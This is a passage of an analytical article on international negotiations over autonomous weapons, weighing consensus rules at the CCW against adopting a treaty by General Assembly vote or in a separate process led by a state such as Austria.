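Three weeks after that vote, the CCW reached a different result on the same question. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, but the CCW requires consensus, so a decision fails if one party objects. The mandate could therefore contain only what Russia and the United States would tolerate.

States have avoided this problem before by negotiating the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, led by Canada and Norway respectively. Each process took less than two years. Campaigners for rules on autonomous weapons could look for a country to lead similar talks. Austria would be an obvious candidate because it held an international conference on the subject in Vienna in 2024.

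States could also adopt a treaty by vote in the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. This route would suit a treaty on autonomous weapons if the group in Geneva produced a good text that only a few states refused to accept. It would be less useful if those states weakened the text first, as they did in September.

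If negotiations left the CCW, the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, a concern Japan has emphasised. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without North Korea, Russia, China and the United States would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Britain also regards the CCW as "uniquely suited" to the task, so some governments that voted for negotiations in October might not follow Austria to another forum.

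There is some historical support for this caution. Russia, China and the United States all accepted the CCW's 1996 rules on mines but never joined the stricter treaty negotiated outside it. Consensus can therefore lead powerful states to accept real, if weaker, obligations, but it does not guarantee that they will. A CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so a government can have prohibitions removed from a draft and then decline to ratify the result. As of May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers.

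Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to work outside the CCW. That may be right, but they can do so without leaving the Geneva talks. Many governments belong to both the 1996 mines protocol and the Mine Ban Treaty. Several states could likewise start work together on a stronger treaty on autonomous weapons while still attending the 2027 sessions. If they wait for the group's report in 2028 before deciding, the CCW will have been discussing these weapons for fourteen years.
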